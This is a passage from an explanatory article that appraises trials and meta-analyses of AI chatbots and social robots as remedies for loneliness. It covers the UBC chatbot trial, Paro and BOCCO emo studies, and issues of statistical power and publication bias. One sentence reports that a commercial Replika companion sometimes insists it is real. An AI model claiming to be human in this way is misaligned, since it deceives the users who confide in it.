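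A trial needs a third group to answer both questions. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) included one in the University of British Columbia trial, described in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot…?* They recruited 296 students in their first term, when many have left old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones, and randomly assigned each to one of three daily activities for two weeks.

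All three activities took place on Discord, a messaging app. One group chatted with "Sam", an AI friend that the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and instructed to listen, show empathy and validate the student's feelings. Another group texted a randomly chosen first-year student also in the study. The third wrote one sentence a day about what they had done. Students with a partner, human or AI, needed to send only one message a day but sent about eight to ten, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026).

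The students filled in the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. Forbes' *The Truth About Those Misleading Headlines Proclaiming That Humans Outdo AI* gives the final averages and their standard errors, which are enough to roughly calculate effect sizes and confidence intervals.

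| Daily activity | Loneliness on day 15 (1 to 4) | Reduction compared with the journal (95% interval) | Approximate d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting a student | 1.85 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Chatting with Sam | 1.98 | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.2 to 0.3) |
| One-sentence journal | 2.00 | – | – |

The last column assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 on this four-point average, equivalent to the 10 points on the full scale that Murayama and Takase assumed for their robot trial. If the students' scores varied less than that, the effect sizes would be somewhat larger. The calculation also treats each student as independent, but two people who text each other may end up with similar scores, so the true intervals for the human group may be a little wider.

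The trial therefore can't rule out a small benefit from the chatbot. The best estimate is close to zero, but the interval runs from a reduction in loneliness of about 0.3 standard deviations to a slight increase. A medium-sized benefit looks unlikely. UBC Psychology's description of the chatbot as "no more effective than journaling" matches what the researchers observed, but the result doesn't establish that the two are equally effective.

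The evidence that texting a person helped more than chatting with the chatbot is firmer. By the same rough calculation, students who texted a person ended up 0.13 points less lonely than those who chatted with Sam, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.23. The small Harvard comparison with a human stranger covered only one session.

Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, which fits the other evidence for momentary relief. The journal was also a fairly weak comparison, since a sentence takes less time than eight messages. If time and attention were enough to reduce lasting loneliness, Sam should have had an advantage.

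Petrova notes that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement. That might help explain Sam's poor result, but some improvement was possible, because texting a fellow student lowered loneliness in the same population.

A more serious objection, which De Freitas raises in his review of companion research, is that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. He is right that this makes the comparison less even. Some of the benefit may have come from having seen their partner's face, or from knowing that they might meet again on campus. We would need a trial with partners who never meet to find out how much. But the objection applies only to the comparison between Sam and people. Sam also did no better than the journal, and the students with journals hadn't met a partner either.

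The human partners also had advantages that lasted beyond the first meeting. Freeland Fisher reports in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 37% of the human group exchanged contact details, and the researchers suggest that some students may have joined a study session or a volleyball team through their partner. Sam couldn't invite anyone to anything, and Forbes points out that nobody had given it detailed information about the university. These advantages are unfair if the question is whether a chatbot's conversation is as good as a person's, but they belong in a comparison of chatbots with friends, because friends also introduce people to each other.

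De Freitas also objects that it was unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. A chatbot that couldn't would be a poor test of companionship. But Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had given Sam a built-in memory, so that it could bring up a barbecue a student had mentioned three days before. We don't know how well the memory worked in practice.

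Sam may also have been too restrained to represent commercial companions. Freeland Fisher quotes its instructions, which described it as "not a human peer" and barred it from pressing students to reveal things about themselves. By contrast, her own Replika "boyfriend" sometimes insists that it is real and offers to introduce her to its mother. GPT-4o mini was also a dated model when the paper appeared. These are good reasons not to assume that every companion would do as badly as Sam. But Guingrich and Graziano tested Replika itself, for a week longer, and also found no clear reduction in loneliness.

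The researchers used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam's messages scored as more empathetic than the students', so Sam's problem was probably not a lack of warmth. The students, however, showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel less lonely. The idea is reasonable, but the trial didn't test it, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to give more or less support.

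Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, told UBC Psychology that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. First-year students live among thousands of possible friends, so it makes sense to compare Sam with a fellow student. For a housebound widow with no visitors, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all, so a comparison with people who carry on as usual would be more useful to her.

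## Which part of a robot programme does the work

Comparing a robot with carrying on as usual has a drawback, because people who are given a robot in a trial usually get human attention too. Somebody delivers the robot, explains it and often sits with the participant while they use it. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) reviews 26 studies, 22 of which state whether anyone helped during the sessions. In 20 of those 22, a care worker, relative, researcher or student was there.

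Suppose a nursing home starts a weekly "seal hour". A care worker brings a robotic seal to the lounge, and six residents gather round and end up talking about the pets they used to have. Two months later, they are less lonely than residents randomly assigned to carry on as usual. That would be good evidence that the seal hour helps. But the seal came with a care worker, a group and a conversation, and a box of old photographs might have helped just as much. To find out what the seal contributed, researchers would have to run the same hour with something else in its place.

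### The Tokyo trial

The BOCCO emo trial in and around Tokyo tested a package of this kind. The participants were 82 years old on average, and 94% were women. The control group received no service for four weeks.

Staff from SECOM, one of the two companies that provided the service, visited each person in the robot group at home to set up the robot and teach them to use it. The human operators who wrote its replies were available at any hour. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, with individuals ranging from 1 to 18. Besides reminders and messages from relatives, the robot delivered automatic quizzes and small activities every morning and evening.

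Murayama and Takase found that average loneliness on the UCLA scale fell from 41.2 to 37.4 in the robot group and from 39.3 to 38.9 in the control group. Using a statistical model, they estimated the difference between the two changes at 3.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9), an effect size of about 0.3. The interval excludes the 7-point difference they had planned for, based on an earlier study of Paro. Wellbeing on the 25-point WHO-5 rose by 1.9 points more with the robot (0.1 to 3.7). They found no clear difference in depression, self-rated health, laughter, trust or contact with other people.

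So the package probably helped a little, and the operators are the most likely reason. A lonely person who can get a sympathetic answer from a human at three in the morning has something close to a telephone helpline, delivered through a robot. A 90-year-old participant said that talking to BOCCO was much like talking to a person and that she found this reassuring. An 89-year-old was happy to talk to her daughter and grandchildren through it.

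The robot doesn't seem to have worked by getting people to have more contact with their friends and family. Both groups reported about 37 contacts a month before and after the trial. But the interval for the difference runs from about 8 fewer contacts to 8 more, so we can't exclude a useful change. The questions covered only meetings, calls and similar contact with friends, neighbours and relatives, so they would have missed the conversations with operators.

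SECOM's staff handed out the questionnaires when they installed the robot and again when they took it away. People filled them in by themselves, but someone who has just had a friendly visit from the company may feel less lonely that day, or more generous towards the service. The paper doesn't report who brought the questionnaires to the control group, so the two groups may also have had different kinds of visits.

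Murayama and Takase acknowledge that the operators may have helped to relieve loneliness. They still conclude that their findings are probably "generalizable to a broader range of social and communication robots", because many participants described experiences like those of people with fully automated robots. This isn't a good reason, because people can say similar things about two products when only one has made a difference. The paper also reports that participants found the speech authentic because humans had written it.

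Evidence from automated robots is mixed. Murayama and Takase cite a care-home trial in which the humanoid robot Pepper made no significant difference to loneliness. But *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among those with an AI care robot than in a control group. Automated robots may well help some people, but the Tokyo trial is not evidence that they do. A better test would give two groups BOCCO emo, with humans writing the replies for one group and a language model writing them for the other. A third group could talk to the same operators by phone, without a robot.

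The control group later had the robot for four weeks too, which could have provided a second test of its effect. In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) combined both groups' results and found that loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points while people had the robot. Loneliness had fallen by 3.7 points in the original robot group, so it must have fallen by only about 1.5 in the other. Yet they also report that, after adjustment for age, health and other characteristics, the original robot group improved by about 3 points less than the other group. Adjustment shouldn't usually change a comparison between randomly assigned groups this much, and the researchers call the result difficult to explain.

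In the new paper, people with little social contact beforehand tended to improve more. This may be because conversation produced the benefit, but there are several other possible explanations. Murayama and Takase treat it as a hypothesis for future trials, because they didn't compare how these people did with and without the robot.

### The same seal, switched off

A large Australian trial came much closer to isolating the effect of the robotic features. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes to groups so that residents in one group wouldn't come across another group's seal. In nine homes, residents got Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten others, they got Paro with its robotic features disabled, leaving a plush toy of the same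 size, weight and appearance. The remaining nine homes provided usual care.

A research assistant handed over the seal with the same short script every time, left the resident alone with it, and came back after 15 minutes. So both seal groups got the same visits and the same soft object to hold. Any advantage of the working seal must have come from its movements, sounds and responses to touch.

The researchers filmed residents and measured how long they showed various emotions and behaviours. For the seal groups, they compared each 15-minute session with the 15 minutes before it. Care staff also rated residents' agitation over the previous two weeks on a questionnaire with scores from 14 to 70. The table splits the working seal's advantage over usual care into the part seen with the switched-off seal and the part added by switching it on. Positive numbers are improvements, and the brackets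 contain 95% intervals.

| Outcome at ten weeks | Switched-off seal compared with usual care | Working seal compared with switched-off seal | Working seal compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less agitation on video | 2.1 (−0.5 to 4.6) | 1.3 (−1.7 to 4.2) | 3.3 (0.9 to 5.8) |
| More pleasure on video | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.7) | 1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) |
| Less time showing no emotion on video | 3.6 (1.3 to 5.9) | −0.5 (−2.9 to 1.9) | 3.1 (0.5 to 5.7) |
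| Less agitation according to staff | 0.9 (−4.1 to 5.9) | 1.0 (−3.8 to 5.8) | 1.9 (−2.0 to 5.8) |

Without the switched-off seal, Moyle and colleagues would have had only the last column, and readers would probably have credited the robot with all three improvements on video. By the best estimates, the toy accounts for about three-fifths of the reduction in agitation and all of the reduction in emotionless time. The machinery seems to have mattered more for pleasure, where the toy accounts for less than a third of the improvement.

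These shares are very uncertain. In every row, the interval for the difference between the working seal and the switched-off one includes zero. For pleasure and both measures of agitation, it also includes effects as large as the robot's whole estimated advantage over usual care, so the trial doesn't establish that the machinery is useless for mood or agitation. The staff ratings are even weaker evidence, because many care workers didn't complete them and the published changes cover only about half of the residents.

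The machinery did clearly increase engagement. Residents looked at the working seal much more than at the toy (d = 0.61) and talked to it somewhat more (d = 0.29). We would expect people to look more at something that moves and squeaks, so this isn't in itself a benefit to wellbeing. But most of these residents spent their afternoons sitting, lying down, sleeping or wandering about, and Moyle and colleagues reasonably consider getting their attention at all worthwhile.

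Residents who had the working seal also showed slightly more anger in the first weeks. Judging from the videos, the cause was usually something about the session, such as the seal interrupting what a resident was doing, other people handling it, or the assistant taking it away. These are also effects of the programme, and a different timetable might avoid some of them.

Few other researchers have used this kind of comparison. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 papers on randomised trials. Only four compare Paro with a soft toy, and those four appear to come from two trials, the Australian one and a smaller one in Denmark. Most of the others used ordinary care or another activity, such as reading, crafts or bingo, as the comparison.

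Toys can also bring people together. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a study of 30 care-home residents with dementia, who received either Paro or a stuffed lion. Residents talked more to Paro than to the lion, but both groups interacted more with staff. If loneliness falls because a furry object gives a resident and a nurse something to talk about, the object may not need to be a robot.

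### Dogs and hospital visits

Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008) compared Sony's robot dog AIBO with a living dog in nursing homes. Residents who had visits from either dog became less lonely than residents who had no visits. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) included 19 studies of robotic pets, and this was the only one that used AIBO.

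This is encouraging for homes that can't have animals, because it suggests that a robot might stand in for a dog. But using a living dog as the control only shows how the robot compares with a pet, not how either compares with an extra visit alone. If visits with AIBO and visits with a dog both reduce loneliness, AIBO may be as comforting as a dog, or residents may have been glad that somebody came. The Danish trial that Lu and colleagues list was better designed for this question because it compared three kinds of visit, with a living dog, Paro or a toy cat.

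Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) compared Paro with human attention in a trial of hospital patients with dementia, delirium or both, reported in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*. They gave 45 patients two one-hour sessions with Paro and 42 patients two sessions with a research assistant. They scored agitation and pain before each session and every 20 minutes during it.

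Agitation started at 9.3 in the Paro group and 9.4 in the control group. After 20 minutes it was 3.9 with Paro and 7.0 with the assistant. In a before-and-after study, the whole 5.4-point fall would be attributed to Paro. But agitation also fell by 2.4 points in the control group, either because of the company or because upset patients tend to calm down, so only about 3 points are attributable to Paro. Agitation remained lower with Paro for the rest of the hour, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

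Cacchione and colleagues found lower pain scores with Paro 20 minutes into the first session (1.6 against 2.3) and at the end of it (0.9 against 1.8), but no differences between the groups on the second day.

The comparison between groups therefore supports the title's claim for the first session only. Staff gave each patient two scores, three times on each of two days, which makes twelve comparisons between the groups. Three clearly favoured Paro. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the early effect is probably real. But the staff judged both scores by watching the patients, and presumably could see who had a seal. A patient busy stroking a seal may look as if they are in less pain when they aren't. Still, twenty minutes of calm can be valuable on a hospital ward, for instance while a nurse changes a dressing.

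### An active robot and a quiet one

Researchers in China planned a more direct test with LOVOT, a small, soft robot on wheels. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a pilot study of LOVOT in which people became less lonely over time, but the study had only 15 participants and no control group, so better evidence would be useful.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being(RoSEW)*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, was first registered in August 2025 with a plan to assign 60 care-home residents to three groups for a month. One group would have an active LOVOT robot that approached people, followed them around and responded to voices. Another would have the same robot sitting still, which would purr or move its eyes a little but never start an interaction. The third would have no robot and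 would do staff-led activities such as board games. The medical school said earlier research had mostly compared having a robot with not having one, and that this trial would test how much the robot's activity matters.

The design is good because both robot groups would have had the same soft body to hold for the same 20 to 30 minutes a day. But with 20 people in each group, the trial was too small. If loneliness scores varied as much as they did in Tokyo, a 95% interval would extend about 3.5 points in each direction, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the 3.1 points found there.

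The registry entry with the same number, NCT07102017, now describes a different trial. Chang and a coauthor have published its protocol, which gives the registration date as 16 November 2025. The new plan drops the quiet robot and is for 100 people aged 65 or over at a community centre in Fuzhou, with 16 sessions over eight weeks. One group personalises its LOVOT in a "co-design ceremony", another gets a standard LOVOT, and a control group gets usual care with extra attention.

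The new trial could still show whether a standard LOVOT does more than human attention. It is less able to show what personalisation adds, because a health professional leads the ceremony and later tells participants that the robot remembers them. If the personalised group does best, some of the benefit may come from the professional's involvement.

The university last updated the entry in November 2025, when it listed the trial as active but no longer recruiting, with completion due in April 2026. No results have appeared, and it is unclear whether the comparison of active and quiet robots took place.

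### What a care home needs to know

A care-home manager might reply that none of this matters much, because nobody proposes leaving residents alone with a robot seal. If the whole programme makes residents happier than they would otherwise be, the home can buy it without knowing why it works.

Much of the research supports treating the robot as one part of a programme. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends regular sessions with trained staff and warns against simply leaving a robot in a common room. Jin, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*, also conclude that robots work best when carers take part and follow a structured plan. On this view, the Australian trial did not test Paro fairly, because the assistants left the room. A care worker might be able to do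 more with a robotic seal that responds than with one that doesn't.

But if robots help most when staff are involved, the staff may be doing most of the helping. To find out, researchers could give residents a working or a switched-off seal, with or without a care worker, making four groups. If the care worker's presence increased the working seal's advantage over the switched-off one, the manager would be right that robots and staff belong together.

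*The cost-effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal, to reduce agitation* (Mervin, Moyle and colleagues, 2018) estimates costs over the ten weeks of the Australian trial. Paro cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the plush toy cost $37.26 more. Each point of reduced agitation on the staff questionnaire cost $13.01 with Paro and $12.85 with the toy. The 16-cent difference isn't meaningful, especially since the groups' agitation scores didn't differ significantly. Both options looked cheap compared with published estimates for group activities and sensory therapies, but a home with little money would have reason to try the toy first, as Moyle and colleagues suggest.

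Evidence for a package also applies only to programmes that keep the package intact. A city that bought BOCCO emo because of the Tokyo trial, then replaced the night-shift operators with a chatbot, would be running an untested programme. So would a care home that bought a Paro because of a trial with trained facilitators, then couldn't spare anyone to bring it round. Moyle and colleagues advise against using Paro to replace staff time, and suggest using it when staff are unavoidably busy elsewhere.

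## Small samples, selective publication and pooled results

Even a trial with a well-chosen comparison group can mislead if too few people take part. Shanghai Jiao Tong University first planned its LOVOT trial with 20 residents in each group, which is not unusually small for this field. Small trials often miss real benefits, and those that do find a benefit tend to overestimate it.

Researchers try to overcome the problems of small studies with meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of the effect sizes from many studies. This handles some of the problems well but others badly. Recent meta-analyses of AI companions have reached different conclusions even though they included some of the same studies.

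### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the product really has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. They call a result significant if a product with no effect would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

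n = 15.7 / d².

The 15.7 comes from the bell curve. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to be significant, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. The standard error of d is about √(2/n), so d must equal 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² / d², or 15.7 / d².

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. A study needs about 32 people per group to detect a d of 0.7, about 174 for a d of 0.3, and about 393 for a d of 0.2.

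Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for how lonely each person was at the start, because much of the variation in final scores already existed then. If the correlation between first and last scores is r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With Russell's correlation of 0.73 for the UCLA scale, a study that needed 174 people per group would need about 81. That is still more than any of the controlled robot studies discussed below had.

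### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Suppose a companion really reduces loneliness by a d of 0.3, and many teams test it in trials of different sizes. We can also use the formula's assumptions to work out what they would find.

| People per group | Smallest d that counts as significant | Chance of a significant benefit | Average d among significant benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
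| 20 | 0.62 | 16% | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 32% | 0.52 |
| 174 | 0.21 | 80% | 0.34 |

With 20 people per group, a team can't get a significant result unless its estimate is at least twice the true effect. Even when every team does its work properly, chance leads some to overestimate the effect and others to underestimate it. Averaging all the trials would give about the right answer, but the average will be too high if most of the published results are overestimates.

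An exaggerated effect can also make later trials too small. A researcher who uses a published d of 0.79 to calculate a sample size will recruit 25 people per group. If the true effect is 0.3, a trial of that size will fail to detect it about four times in five. Something like this may have happened in Tokyo, where the BOCCO emo team took its assumed d of 0.7 from an earlier study of Paro.

### Testing many outcomes

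Measuring many outcomes also makes it more likely that a study will find a significant result by chance. If a product has no effect, each outcome still has a 5% chance of a significant result. With eight independent outcomes, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Outcomes such as loneliness and depression usually rise and fall together, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

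Some reviews of small studies are less impressive than they sound. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being* (Nyakhar and Wang, 2025) reviewed nine studies of college students and found that eight reported a significant improvement in at least one outcome. Together, the studies used 14 different measures, and most had between 42 and 83 participants in total. With 35 students per group, a trial would detect a true effect of d = 0.3 on any one outcome only about a quarter of the time. Eight successes out of nine would therefore be surprising unless the chatbots were much more effective than that, the researchers had several outcomes to choose from, or other teams found nothing and never published.

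The one exception was also the largest study, which ran two trials of an app called Mind Tutor, with 177 and 250 students, and found that wellbeing hardly changed. Nyakhar and Wang suggest that six weeks may have been too short, but six of the eight successful studies were shorter. The comparison is imperfect because the Mind Tutor team measured wellbeing and mood rather than depression or anxiety, and the reviewers rated the study's quality as poor. The largest effect in the review, a d of 2.79 for wellbeing, came from the smallest study, in which 42 students spent a week with a robot called Jibo and there was no control group.

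### How reviewers look for missing studies

Publication bias arises when favourable results are more likely to be published than null ones. Nobody can count the unpublished studies, but their absence may leave a gap in the pattern of published results.

Reviewers usually start with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the wide end will be empty. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by testing whether effect size depends on a study's precision. Trim-and-fill adds imaginary studies until the funnel is symmetrical, then recalculates the average. A selection model estimates how much more likely significant results were to be included than non-significant ones.

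None of these methods can prove that studies are missing. Small studies may find larger effects for other reasons, such as staff giving each participant more attention. The tests also need a reasonable number of studies, so reviewers often don't use them with fewer than ten.

### Robots and loneliness

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) make the strongest claim for robots in *Wired for companionship*. They pooled 19 studies of older people, with 1,083 participants, and found that robots reduced loneliness with an effect size of d = 0.59. They call this effect large by the standards of research on ageing and describe the evidence as "robust". They defined robots broadly, including Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as well as Paro and AIBO.

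| Studies | People | Reduction in loneliness (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 without a control group | 673 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.64 |
| 8 with a control group | 410 | 0.88 | −0.04 to 1.71, as printed |
| All 19 | 1,083 | 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.92 |

62% of the participants were in studies that couldn't separate the effect of the robot from regression to the mean or other changes over the same period. The other eight studies compared 209 people who had robots with 201 who didn't. Even the largest, with groups of 58 and 60, was slightly too small to have 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.5 without adjusting for starting scores.

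The interval for the controlled studies includes zero, although Mehrabi and Ghezelbash call the result significant. The lower limit of −0.04 is probably a misprint. The interval should be symmetrical around 0.88, so if the upper limit is 1.71, the lower limit must be about 0.05, which would also fit the reported p-value of 0.042. Even the corrected interval runs from almost no benefit to an effect larger than we could reasonably expect from any treatment for loneliness.

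A single trial may have strongly influenced this result. Researchers in Turkey gave a robotic cat to 18 hospital patients on dialysis and compared them with 18 others. The trial supplied four of the 20 effect sizes from controlled studies, and its effects were about 1.9 standard deviations larger than those from studies in people's own homes. The article doesn't give a pooled result that excludes this trial.

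Mehrabi and Ghezelbash argue that controlled studies found larger effects because more rigorous methods measure robots' effects more accurately. This is possible. If lonely residents tend to get worse over the winter, a before-and-after study will show no benefit from a robot that keeps them stable, but a controlled study will. But a control group more often makes the measured effect smaller, as in the Hong Kong chatbot trial, where it reduced the effect from d = 0.51 to d = 0.06.

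We may not need an explanation, because the two kinds of study don't clearly differ. The gap between 0.88 and 0.40 is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.36 (calculated from the article's figures), so it could easily be chance. The setting could also have made the difference, since seven of the eight controlled studies took place in care homes or hospitals, compared with about half of the uncontrolled ones.

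The comparisons between countries are weaker still. The article's abstract reports stronger effects in Japan and Turkey than in the United States, and the authors suggest cultural reasons, such as Japan's familiarity with robots. But the evidence from Japan is one uncontrolled study of AIBO with six people, and the evidence from Turkey is the dialysis trial. That trial is also the only hospital study, so the "Turkey" and "hospital" effects both come from the same 36 patients.

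### Quality scores and the missing null results

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash judged the quality of the studies with a standard checklist but removed three items. Two were about blinding, which means keeping participants or the people who measure the outcomes from knowing who got the product. The third was about allocation concealment, which means keeping whoever enrols participants from knowing or influencing which group the next person will join.

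They are mostly right that participants can't be blinded, since participants can see whether they have a robot. Removing allocation concealment from the quality criteria is harder to justify. They say that studies of this kind rarely use it, but that is a reason to mark the studies down, because concealment is possible whether the treatment is a pill or a robotic cat. A researcher can enrol someone first and only then open a sealed envelope containing the group assignment.

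Without those items, most of the studies look respectable. An uncontrolled study of 18 people with dementia scored 18 out of 24, the same as a randomised trial of Paro in New Zealand, even though the randomised trial had a much stronger design.

The funnel plot was significantly lopsided (Egger's test, p < 0.01). Mehrabi and Ghezelbash acknowledge that small studies with null or unfavourable results may be missing and that their pooled average may therefore be too high. But they argue that the plot could be lopsided even without selective publication, because robots are designed to reduce loneliness and are unlikely to increase it much.

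Even if robots never made anyone lonelier, some small studies would find an increase in loneliness by chance. With 20 people per group and a robot that had no effect, about one study in six would show an increase of at least 0.3 standard deviations. If such results are absent, we still need to explain why. The missing studies may also have found small benefits that weren't statistically significant, which could be just as hard to publish as increases in loneliness.

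The paper's figures also fit poorly with its argument. It estimates that the true effects in controlled studies have a standard deviation of about 1.0 around an average of 0.88, which would mean that roughly one robot programme in five makes people lonelier. That seems unlikely. It is more plausible that one or two extreme results have inflated both the average and the spread.

They also say they addressed publication bias by using robust variance estimation. But this technique adjusts for studies that contribute several related results, and can't account for unpublished studies.

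### Two reviews of conversational agents for older people

Two reviews with overlapping scopes reached different conclusions about loneliness. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) covered talking robots, voice assistants and chatbots for older people without cognitive impairment. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) was limited to randomised trials but included people with dementia and robots that don't talk, such as Paro.

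| | Satake and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness studies pooled | 10 | 3, with 190 people |
| What they compared | Users before and after | Users and a control group |
| Reduction in loneliness | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 95% interval | 0.18 to 0.52 | −1.23 to 2.57 |
| Authors' conclusion | May help reduce loneliness | No significant effect |

Satake and colleagues had planned to compare users with control groups, but too few studies reported the necessary data, so they pooled only the changes among users. The typical study in their review had 18 users, and no study had its outcomes measured by someone who didn't know who had used the product. They warn that regression to the mean and other influences could explain part of the improvement, and note that the few controlled trials found only small differences between groups. Only one study in the review used a large language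 model, and it didn't report the averages needed for pooling, so the figure of 0.35 comes entirely from older technology.

Gou and colleagues used a better comparison, but three trials provide little evidence. Their best estimate is larger than Satake's. The interval around it is very wide because the trials' results differed greatly and because three studies are too few to estimate the variation between studies precisely. Gou and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low on GRADE, a standard system for judging how far to trust a body of research.

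One of the three trials also had an unusual control group. It appears to be the study of 50 people with chronic pain that *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes. Both groups used a voice assistant twice a day, but one had an enhanced version of the routine. The trial could show whether the enhancements helped, but not whether using a voice assistant is better than not using one.

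Gou and colleagues' interval for AI's effect on loneliness runs from −1.23 to 2.57, which is compatible with great benefit, serious harm and no effect. The reasons they give for why AI might fail to relieve loneliness, such as its inability to return affection, may be good, but the analysis hasn't established that it fails. Their evidence on depression is more precise. Across seven trials, symptoms fell by 0.25 more than in the control groups (0.02 to 0.48), mainly because of programmes that trained memory and thinking. Products designed for companionship had no clear effect (0.07, interval −0.33 to 0.47).

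These reviews are not fully independent evidence because they share studies. At least five of the studies in Satake's review are also in Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's. All three reviews include a care-home trial of the robot Pepper with 33 residents.

### Chatbots for young people

Researchers have run many more randomised trials of chatbots for younger people. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found 31 trials with participants mostly aged 15 to 39. They pooled 21 of these trials, with nearly 6,000 people, to measure the effect on overall distress, including depression, anxiety and several other problems. Chatbot users were less distressed afterwards than the control groups, with a standardised difference of −0.35 (−0.46 to −0.24), which we can read like d.

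Most of these products were not companions. Twenty-one of the 31 trials used cognitive behavioural therapy, and 18 used chatbots that followed fixed rules. The trials therefore mostly tested structured exercises delivered by chat, and provide little evidence about friendship with a character on Replika. The effect on life satisfaction and wellbeing was also much smaller, at 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21), and was no longer significant when Feng and colleagues left out two influential studies.

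The tests for publication bias gave mixed results. Egger's test found a lopsided funnel plot (p = 0.01), but trim-and-fill added no studies. Feng and colleagues conclude that publication bias had a negligible effect on the result. That is too reassuring, because trim-and-fill can fail to detect missing studies when true effects vary widely between trials, as they probably do across such different chatbots and problems. Later in the article, Feng and colleagues are more cautious and say that unpublished trials could mean the true effect is smaller.

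Flaws in the trials themselves may be a bigger problem than missing studies. Feng and colleagues rated 25 of the 31 trials as having a high risk of bias, often because many people had dropped out or because participants who knew they had the chatbot were rating their own symptoms. The chatbots also had no significant advantage when the control group had an active alternative, such as their usual treatment. This fits the results of individual trials, where chatbots do best against waitlists.

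Chatbots that generate their own replies are closer to today's companions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials of them and found an average benefit of 0.30 (interval 0.004 to 0.59) for problems such as depression and anxiety. They report 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes in their table add up to about 2,400, probably because they counted participants once for each outcome.

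Zhang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates the range of true effects we might find in a new setting. It runs from −0.85 to 1.67, so even if generative chatbots help on average, a new one could help a great deal or leave people considerably worse off.

They estimated with a selection model that results clearly favouring the chatbot were about 3.5 times as likely to appear in the analysis as other results. Correcting for this would normally lower the average effect, but here the average rose from 0.41 to 0.54. (The starting figure is higher than 0.30 because the model weighted the results differently.) The method was probably unreliable with so few trials and such varied results, so we should take the sign of selective publication seriously but not trust the corrected average.

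Chatbots designed for social interaction had an average effect of 0.77, while those designed for specific tasks had almost none. But this comparison wasn't randomized, and the trials also differed in their participants, lengths and outcomes, so the chatbots' design may not explain the gap. Only one of the 44 effect sizes was for loneliness, so the analysis can't show that companion chatbots reduce it.

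### What pooling can and cannot repair

Pooling trials reduces random error. Five trials with 35 people per group would each usually fail to detect an effect of d = 0.3, but together they have 175 people per group and about 80% power to detect it. This works if the trials are sound, test similar products and are all available. A meta-analysis can also show that results vary too much between trials for a single average to be meaningful.

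Pooling can't remove an error that the studies share. Suppose ten before-and-after studies, each with 20 people, test a robot that reduces loneliness by 0.1, and regression to the mean and hopeful answers add 0.3 to the measured reduction in every study. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.5, the pooled result will be about 0.4, with an interval from roughly 0.26 to 0.54. That interval looks reassuringly narrow but excludes the robot's true effect of 0.1. The funnel plot will also be symmetrical, because every study is wrong by the same amount. The symmetrical plot in Satake's review is therefore reassuring about missing studies, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.35 came from the products.

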